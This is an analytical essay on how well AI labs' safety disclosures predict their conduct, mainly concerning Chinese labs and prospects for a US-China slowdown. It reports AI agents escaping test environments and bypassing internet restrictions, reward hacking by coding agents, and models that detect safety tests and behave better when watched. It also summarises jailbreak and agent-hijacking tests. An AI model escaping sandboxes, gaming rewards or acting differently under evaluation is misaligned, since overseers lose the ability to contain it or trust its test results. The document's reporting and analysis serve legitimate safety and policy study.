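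According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned similar pledges. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another complained that every developer's framework in effect lets the developer relax its rules if competitors don't follow similar ones. If each company waits for the others, none of the frameworks will do much to slow a race.

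Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Meta has enforced an agreement that bars a person from disparaging it, although its written whistleblowing policy looks reasonable. The institute also found that reassuring statements about safety from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

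All five American companies in the index have published safety frameworks, as they promised in the Seoul commitments, though xAI's has little force. Z.ai and Mistral made the same promise and did not keep it.

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but neither had offered to go first. Their conditions required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify.

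Both then paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI went two weeks without using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, to train its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

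OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses slowed the companies down in a very competitive market, so they are better evidence of seriousness than a speech or a system card. But they came after things had gone wrong, and the earlier ones were limited to certain kinds of work and lasted only a few weeks. A company might take such steps to avoid lawsuits and regulation even if it had no particular fear of catastrophe.

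The written commitments were a poor guide to what the companies would do, whether they promised a lot or a little. Anthropic made a firm promise to pause, but it turned out that the company could withdraw it. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work even though their conditions for a joint pause had not been met.

The public knows about these pauses largely because the companies announced them. If Moonshot had delayed a training run for a month over a safety problem, it might not have told anyone, and outsiders would assume it had carried on as usual. Even a comparison based on conduct therefore favours companies that talk about what they do.

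### How closely disclosure and conduct go together

The table gives a rough comparison of each company's Future of Life Institute grades for information sharing and current harms. The current harms grade depends more on benchmark scores, safeguards and incidents than on promises. The last column covers preparation for extreme risks.

| Company | Published framework | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
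|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | B- | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | No | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D | C- | F |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D- | D- | F |
| Mistral | No | D- | F | F |

Companies with better grades for information sharing also tend to have better grades on current harms. With the letters converted to numbers on the institute's scale, the correlation is about 0.79, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But this comes mostly from the gap between the three leading companies and the other six. Among those six, the correlation is only about 0.28. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI all received a D for information sharing, but the two Chinese companies got a C- on current harms while xAI failed. The reviewers had criticized xAI over reports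 that people used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

With so few companies, both figures are very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.95 for all nine companies, and from about -0.69 to 0.89 for the six less open ones. Among those six, more openness could even go with worse conduct.

The true uncertainty is even greater, because this calculation wrongly treats the companies as a random sample. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work under much the same laws and compete for the same researchers, so they may have better records for reasons unrelated to how much they publish. The same panel also gave both sets of grades, so a reviewer impressed by a company's openness might have judged its conduct more generously.

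The grades for existential safety are even weaker evidence of a link between openness and conduct. Six of the nine companies failed, including Meta. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three that passed. Those three scored higher because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. Much of the evidence in this area is published strategies and papers, so companies that publish more would tend to score better regardless of what they do in private.

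A company that publishes a lot about safety probably does somewhat more about it, at least in the areas that outsiders can measure. Among companies that publish little, silence is almost no help in telling which ones behave better. Grading Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun would show how much conduct varies among quiet Chinese labs, but not whether an open Chinese lab behaves better than a quiet one, because none of the nine is yet as open about safety as Anthropic or OpenAI.

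## What is known about testing and safeguards inside Chinese labs

A few press reports and technical papers describe safety work that Chinese labs have done with little publicity, and researchers in several countries have tested the finished models. These reports, papers and tests are better evidence of whether the labs take catastrophic risk seriously than the labs' silence is.

Critics of the labs' safety record may mean that a lab doesn't test its models for dangerous capabilities, that it tests them but gives them weak safeguards, or that it protects its own service but releases weights from which anyone can remove the safeguards. Each complaint needs different evidence. For example, if outsiders find that a model helps hackers, they still don't know whether the developer ran the same test and released the model anyway.

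### What DeepSeek reportedly tested

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, the dangers that come with the most capable AI, without announcing it. Chang and Hsiao relayed the story for the news service DIGITIMES Asia in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The Post cited unnamed sources and gave no details of when DeepSeek did the evaluation or what it covered. DeepSeek published no results and did not comment.

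Nobody outside the company can check this, and it is unclear what the evaluation covered. Chang and Hsiao describe an assessment of risks to "public safety and social stability", which might include biological weapons but could be mostly fraud and politically sensitive content.

The story is still some evidence of testing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if half of the labs that test keep quiet about it, a silent lab has an 18% chance of being one that tests. If a newspaper is three times as likely to print such a story when it is true as when it is false, the chance goes back up to about 40%. The researcher who had heard an anonymous claim about private tests at DeepSeek may have heard it from the same people as the newspaper, so that claim adds little evidence.

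Three months later, Transformer found no sign that DeepSeek had tested V3.2 before releasing it. Both accounts could be right, since DeepSeek might have evaluated its models once in 2025 without requiring an evaluation before every release.

Sarah Sun, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, pointed out that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. Chang and Hsiao explain that Chinese companies have less reason to publish them because Chinese regulators and investors are wary of a model that looks risky. Even so, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory publishes research on frontier risks, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

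### Safety work under other names

Some work relevant to safety is public but easy to miss because the labs treat it as ordinary engineering. One example is work to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. Developers often train a programming agent by asking it to repair faulty software and rewarding it when the repaired program passes a set of tests. If the agent finds the official repair online, it can pass by copying it, and training then reinforces looking for answers instead of solving problems.

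Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking in October 2026. Xiaomi, which is outside the usual nine labs, describes its own methods in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Its researchers noticed in early experiments that their model tended to cheat. They give cases from five software projects in which an agent wrote that it would look for an existing fix and then searched for one. They turned such cases into training examples and prepared the test environments to prevent leaks. They also screened the environments for other ways to cheat and audited the agents' behaviour throughout training.

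This is good evidence that Xiaomi looks for misbehaviour in its agents and tries to correct it, though its motive may be purely commercial. An agent that ignores the limits of its task to get a reward is a small example of the loss of control over AI that people fear. A lab could do useful work on that problem without mentioning the larger danger.

ByteDance's new AI data and safety department seems to work mostly on data. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) relays an account from the Chinese outlet IT Home. Most of the work it lists is finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It has the same rank as Douyin, the company's video app in China, and its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department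 might also test for dangerous capabilities, but nothing in the account suggests that it does.

Mint reports that DeepSeek also advises people who use its models as agents to take safety precautions by limiting what an agent may do, isolating complex tasks and having a person approve important actions. The advice is sensible, but customers have to carry it out themselves.

### What the state-linked institute found

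CAICT, an institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, anonymises most of its results. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 open-source programming models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI. But it published the full results of this evaluation that November. It classed the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

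AI Safety in China reports that testers without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. It also reports that the models refused fewer than 40% of requests when testers used more advanced prompts to get around their safeguards. When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

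Although the ratings are anonymous, at least five of Alibaba's nine models must have been rated medium or high risk, because only four of the 15 models were rated better than medium. The ratings don't support a similar conclusion about Z.ai or DeepSeek, because either company's models could all be among those four.

These tests are less clear evidence of the labs' own practice. Companies that registered for the 2026 tests presumably see their own results, but CAICT could have downloaded the 2025 models and tested them without the companies' help. According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

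CAICT has also concentrated on lesser dangers. Its original benchmark, from April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but its update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, or models making things up. All 15 models in that update hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT rarely names the models it tests, but it did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with the financial technology company Ant Group. It reported that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories.

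In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. The report did not discuss biological or nuclear weapons. Three months later, CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. But AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test for the rest.

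CAICT's published 2026 results concern agents. Those that run on a user's own device seldom produced harmful text, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A second round of tests, on agents like the popular OpenClaw software, had a similar result, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*. Rules that focus on a model's text output would tend to produce this pattern, since a company can satisfy them without controlling what an agent does.

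### American and British tests

The most detailed outside tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and later Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was released that November. CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A model's skill at hacking or mathematics affects how much harm weak safeguards could do, but it doesn't show how careful the developer is.

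CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as capabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Overall, it was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. These tasks did not state a malicious purpose. Security professionals also write exploits, to show that a flaw needs fixing, so a blanket refusal would make the model less useful to them. Still, a safeguard that works mainly when users admit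 to bad intentions would do little to stop a competent criminal.

In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and its answers were more detailed than those of the American models. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how fully, so some of the answers may have been wrong.

The model did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in, say, an e-mail to make an agent work for them. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI developed new attacks automatically, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security, though it had published a CyberGym score for the earlier GLM-5.

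In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 exploit-building tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

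The two institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours for it. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company would usually be harder to attack.

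The institutes published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot released them anyway, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. It may have thought the risk acceptable because several closed models were better at cyberattacks. But unlike the developers of those models, Moonshot gave up control of Kimi K3 when it released the weights.

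DeepSeek's cyber safeguards also seem weak. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had found them very easy to get around.

### How far to trust these tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The department administers the export controls on chips. CAISI has agreements with the major AI laboratories to test their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point. CAISI therefore works with competitors of the Chinese companies it evaluates, and its findings could support policies that its own department enforces.

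There are also reasons to trust CAISI's results. It explains its methods at length and reports findings that favour Z.ai, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores before relying on its own copy of the model. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, endorsed the findings on Kimi K3.

A more serious problem is that CAISI tested safeguards differently for American and Chinese models. It tested the American models as the public uses them, with separate filters that screen questions and answers. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no filters added, and did not test the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run. CAISI acknowledges that those services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

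The comparison is a fair measure of what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, though it may overstate how safe the downloaded model is because CAISI did not test copies with the built-in refusals removed. It does not reliably show how hard Z.ai tries to protect its own service, which may have filters that CAISI never encountered.

Some of the tests were also small. If GLM-5.2 refused a quarter of exploit-building tasks in general, it would still have about a 6% chance of accepting ten in a row. Other researchers can't repeat CAISI's tests of cyber and biology refusals, because CAISI keeps the questions private.

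Even a well-designed test may be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, placed several models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured how often each model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score, at nearly 80%.

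The problem therefore also exists outside China, and a low score isn't necessarily reassuring. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, because V4 Pro identified the situations as fictional but did not consistently act on this. Clement Neo, a co-founder of the lab, thinks the main difference is that Western labs have invested heavily in research on the problem.

Models usually behave better when they detect that they are being tested. This makes good results, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, harder to trust, but it gives little reason to discount bad ones. A model that helps with an attack even when it detects a likely test will probably help a real attacker too.

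### How Moonshot responded to criticism

Moonshot's response to outside criticism is the easiest to follow of any Chinese lab's. In July 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Ghosh reports in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the models also made recommendations and suggested further ideas. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, and its business benefits from alarming results.

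K2.6 was among the models that had resisted an old, widely known jailbreak in Neo Research's tests, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro had not. Mindgard's result is compatible with this because Mindgard used a more complex method. Together, the two results suggest that Moonshot had protected K2.6 against casual misuse but not against a determined expert.

Mindgard informed Moonshot of its findings on 27 July, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. That was also Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights, so even a quick fix would probably have come too late for people who downloaded the first version. Moonshot did not dispute the findings, and said it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard. It welcomed outside testing but criticized Mindgard for going public. Mindgard's founder replied that Moonshot had received notice and that he had withheld the important details of the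 method.

In August, the research firm Frontier Security said that Kimi K3 had escaped from a cybersecurity test environment developed by the British institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). Such an escape could result from flaws in the environment or from the model's misbehavior, and agents from American labs have also escaped from their test environments.

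Moonshot took a more substantial step in October, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody has independently verified the figures.

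If the scores are the share of tasks completed, the measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The model was still better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so Moonshot only slowed the growth of this ability.

This kind of safeguard suits open-weight models better than refusals do. Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals fairly easily, but restoring knowledge it never learned takes more skill and money because they would have to train it on the missing material.

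The comparison is also direct evidence of private testing, because Moonshot had to measure the cyber abilities of both versions to make it. The company could have invented the numbers, but outsiders could test K3.1 Pro once Moonshot published the weights, which it planned to do by 4 November.

Moonshot's motives are less clear. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws, so the company may have been preparing for new rules. Moonshot also said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A lab that trails the leaders gives up little by making this promise. If the promise allows any model weaker than the best closed one, Moonshot could go on releasing models that are more dangerous than anything people can now download.

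### Which complaint fits which lab

The table gives the main evidence on the five labs about which something is known. Its last column shows which of the three complaints the evidence best supports.

| Lab | Signs of its own testing | What outsiders found | Best-supported complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published safety results for R1; unconfirmed report of a frontier-risk evaluation | Cyber safeguards easy to get around; an old jailbreak worked on V4 Pro | It tests to some extent but safeguards weakly |
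| Moonshot | Its own cyber benchmark for K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 attempted cyberattacks; two Kimi models discussed biological weapons | It tests for cyber risk, but safeguards were weak up to K3 |
| Z.ai | A published cyber score for GLM-5 | GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but no exploit-building tasks | It releases weights with removable safeguards |
| Alibaba | Disclosures about misalignment | At least five of nine programming models at medium or high risk in 2025; Qwen3.6-Max resisted an old jailbreak | Unclear |
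| ByteDance | A new data and safety department | No outside results to go on | Unclear |

The judgment on Z.ai is partly a guess, because CAISI did not test the company's own service, where safeguards may also be weak. The China Media Project's jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's website, which is some evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak for its own users as well as for people who download the model.

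No one can show that any of these labs does no testing. But the evidence for private tests is mostly about cyberattacks, and labs may also have a commercial reason to run those, since cyber skill helps sell a programming model. Apart from the unconfirmed story about DeepSeek, there is no good evidence that any of the five labs privately tests whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. It is quite possible that they don't test for that risk at all. The unnamed developer with an internal framework for its agents might be an exception, but it could be any of several companies.

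The complaint that safeguards can be removed applies to any company that releases weights, including Meta and Google, so it can't show that Chinese developers care less about safety than American ones. A lab's decision to hold back a model's weights because of a test result would be more revealing. According to AI Safety in China, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September. That might have been a precaution of this kind, but companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons.

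## Whether the labs' silence shows that China will not slow down

Even if every Chinese lab were indifferent to catastrophic risk, China might still slow down, because the government can overrule them. Regulators can hold back a product, and the Communist Party leadership can remake an industry or push it to go faster. Whether China slows down therefore depends mainly on what its leaders want. Chinese officials have often talked about AI risk, in public and with the United States, and their statements are better evidence of what the leaders want than the labs' technical reports are.

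### Who could slow Chinese AI

A lab can delay its own model, but it risks losing customers if its rivals carry on. A slowdown across the industry would almost certainly need government involvement.

In 2023, regulators delayed the launch of Chinese chatbots. Companies held them back for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its rules on generative AI, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. They released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The companies presumably wanted to launch sooner, so their wishes would have been a poor guide to when they did.

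But this delayed only the public release of chatbots, and companies could keep training new models in the meantime. People who want to slow frontier AI also worry about what happens inside a lab before a launch, such as agents escaping from a test. Open weights are a further difficulty, because a release is irreversible. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about Chinese technology, discussed whether Beijing could catch a very dangerous model before its weights came out. *Kimi and Xi* mentions scenarios for Chinese AI governance that range from letting companies release what they like to full nationalization.

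The Party leadership has gone much further with other technology companies. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, the authorities stopped Ant Group, the financial technology company founded by Jack Ma, from going ahead with what would have been the largest stock market listing in history. Ma had criticized financial regulators in a speech the month before. In 2021 the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in school subjects, and limited under-18s to about three hours of online games a week. What these companies published about the dangers of lending, tutoring or games would have given almost no warning of these measures.

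Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, who has toured some of the labs, thinks people in China's AI industry may wonder whether what happened to Ma will happen to them. She suggests that Xi Jinping praised open models in his July speech partly to reassure them that the government was on their side.

These cases show that Beijing can restrain its technology companies, but not that it would restrain AI. Its leaders could do without a large tutoring industry, but they are counting on AI for economic growth, and since early 2026 they have pushed companies to use it in every industry. The cases are therefore only weak evidence that China will slow down, though they are a good reason not to infer the state's plans from the labs' attitudes.

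Under the invented figures used earlier, the labs' silence makes little difference to the chance that China joins a mutual slowdown. A lab has a 52% chance of taking catastrophic risk seriously, which falls to about 47% when the lab is silent, if half of the labs that test keep quiet about it. If the labs are treated as a single group, and China has a 30% chance of joining when they take the risk seriously and a 20% chance when they don't, their silence lowers the chance that China joins from 25.2% to 24.7%. Even if the labs' attitude mattered far more, with chances of 50% and 10%, their silence would lower it only from about 31% to 29%.

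### How China answered the call for a slowdown

An explicit refusal is better evidence than silence that China will not slow down, and China's first responses to Amodei's essay sounded like refusals. The day after the essay appeared, the state-run Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. On 14 September China Daily accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The same day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

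Most of these complaints were about who would make the rules. China Daily compared the three companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Global Times argued that leaving China out would make loss of control more likely, which would make little sense if it thought the danger was imaginary.

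A government that meant to refuse any slowdown might also prefer to complain about being left out, so the editorials don't show whether China meant to refuse.

Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the response was less dismissive than it looked. On the Trivium China Podcast, she argued that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She also thinks that people who see the response as a dismissal overlook how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning.

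An essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, fits her reading. CNA reports that he warned of serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure from advanced American models, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A minister with this fear has a reason to want American labs to slow down, but also a reason to want Chinese labs to catch up so that China can defend itself. A government may therefore take the risk seriously and still not want to slow down. A slowdown also remains possible even if a lab is indifferent to the risk.

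The clearest refusal from inside a lab came from the DeepSeek engineer quoted by Nikkei Asia, who distrusted Anthropic and OpenAI. In February, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. DeepSeek also built its following on open-weight models, which a slowdown run by competitors with closed models might threaten. So the engineer had reasons to reject this plan that would not apply to a limit set by Beijing. He was also one employee, with no evident authority to speak for DeepSeek.

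Nikkei's count of 16 Chinese models released in one month is better evidence in one way, because it concerns what companies did. But developers usually take months to build a model, so much of the work on these must have been done before Amodei published his essay. The count also doesn't distinguish small updates from new flagships, and a company can keep releasing models while it slows work on the next one. It would show that Chinese labs are less willing to slow down than American ones only if the Americans had released far fewer. Still, it shows little sign that Chinese companies felt pressure to join in.

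Gao Wen's remarks in Hong Kong also sounded like a refusal, but he made an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, which are the systems that most worry people who want a slowdown. His exception could justify strict limits on frontier AI if officials applied it broadly, but it would justify almost none if they waited for proof that a system had already changed its goals.

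### What officials say about losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before the argument over pacing. The AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, includes a scenario in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, until it competes with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival. The third version followed in September 2026.

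Few Chinese labs have published anything this explicit. Anyone who treats the labs' silence as a sign of what China thinks should give these documents more weight, because they come from the state.

The framework is guidance, though, and sets no binding duties tied to a model's capabilities. A SemiAnalysis review published a month after the third version appeared still found that China's binding rules dealt mainly with applications. A lab would not have to stop work on a new model that turned out to be alarmingly good at cyberattacks.

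The Chinese government has been more specific about agents. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

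China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse said it would be the first such standard in the world, according to CNA. If it has real penalties, it will be much better evidence of the government's intentions than the framework. But a company could comply with a standard on how agents behave and still develop new models as fast as before.

Tse thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". As the head of a safety organisation in Beijing, he knows the Chinese experts well, but he may hear more from the worried ones. Agreement among experts doesn't show what the Party leadership would give up for safety.

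Xi's speech in Shanghai is the best evidence of how the leadership ranks its priorities. He mentioned loss of control but talked a good deal about open models and sharing AI with other countries. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, thinks nearly all Chinese policy documents treat AI as a normal technology that should be as cheap and widespread as possible. His colleague Aqib Zakaria compared this with the Chinese view of the internet as something to spread widely and keep safe with good cybersecurity. If they are right, Beijing sees no emergency and so isn't planning to slow down. Schneider thinks it could change its mind quickly if it faced something much more frightening.

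Sceptics reply that officials can talk about safety without acting on it. Schneider himself advised anyone who had read only this speech by Xi to be somewhat sceptical of it. He compared it to Xi's 2017 Davos address, which presented China as open for business shortly before Beijing began a campaign of economic coercion against South Korea. A similar objection applies to the China AI Safety and Development Association, because it is a network of institutions and not a regulator.

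This is a good reason to discount the speech, but it applies equally to the hostile editorials, because accusing Amodei of a Cold War plot required no more of China than promising that AI would stay under human control. Guidance for domestic companies is slightly harder to dismiss, because officials will eventually have to apply it or explain why they haven't.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware and finding software flaws. The controls would cost Chinese labs some revenue, because they increasingly depend on foreign customers. The proposal suggests that Beijing will limit what its labs can sell when it sees a threat to security. But the controls would not restrict who can develop the tools, and a government that simply wanted to keep the best cyber tools for itself might propose the same rules.

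### The talks with Washington

About a week after the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI under President Trump. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led it during trade talks in New York. According to Guancha, a Chinese news site relaying an Axios report, Bessent had said beforehand that he was willing to discuss shared risks and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Neither government's public statements that month reliably indicated whether it would talk.

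The presidents then met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments described the Washington agreement in nearly the same terms, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both descriptions side by side. Their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differed more. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives Trump's.

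| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump announced "joint guardrails"; Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions | The two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

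Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and the understanding on military AI is equally vague. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the meeting. Neither government has explained how to verify compliance. The understanding resembles Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the new understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

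Between the two summits, Chinese officials kept offering to talk. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, the spokesman who had complained of fearmongering, said China was willing to stay in touch with Washington through the AI dialogue, though he wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported his remarks. In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

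United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments planned their second dialogue for 27 November. Bessent expected them to exchange ideas on how to test advanced models before release, which would have brought the talks closer to what safety researchers want. In early December it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place.

Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thought the chance of talks on AI safety had narrowed after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to.

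The incident channel also needs a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks an obvious trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has pointed out that without a channel, it's unclear how one government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack.

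Even a good channel between governments would not slow anyone down. Gilad Abiri observed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that governments can use one only after something has gone wrong. He thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

Other American specialists expect little beyond what has already been agreed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But these doubts are about both governments, so they don't support the claim that China in particular is the obstacle.

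The two governments have not agreed to anything that would delay a training run. The talks are still useful evidence, because Beijing treated an American proposal with contempt but still discussed the same dangers with American officials a few days later.

### Which slowdown China has refused

In September 2026 China rejected a slowdown proposed by the heads of American companies. A government could reject that proposal and still accept limits that it had helped write, that applied equally to its rival and that it could verify.

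Nobody has offered China a deal like that. Trump had rejected a slowdown himself, and in Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Inferring from China's conduct so far that it would refuse such a deal is another argument from silence. It is weaker than the argument about the labs, because they have at least had the chance to publish.

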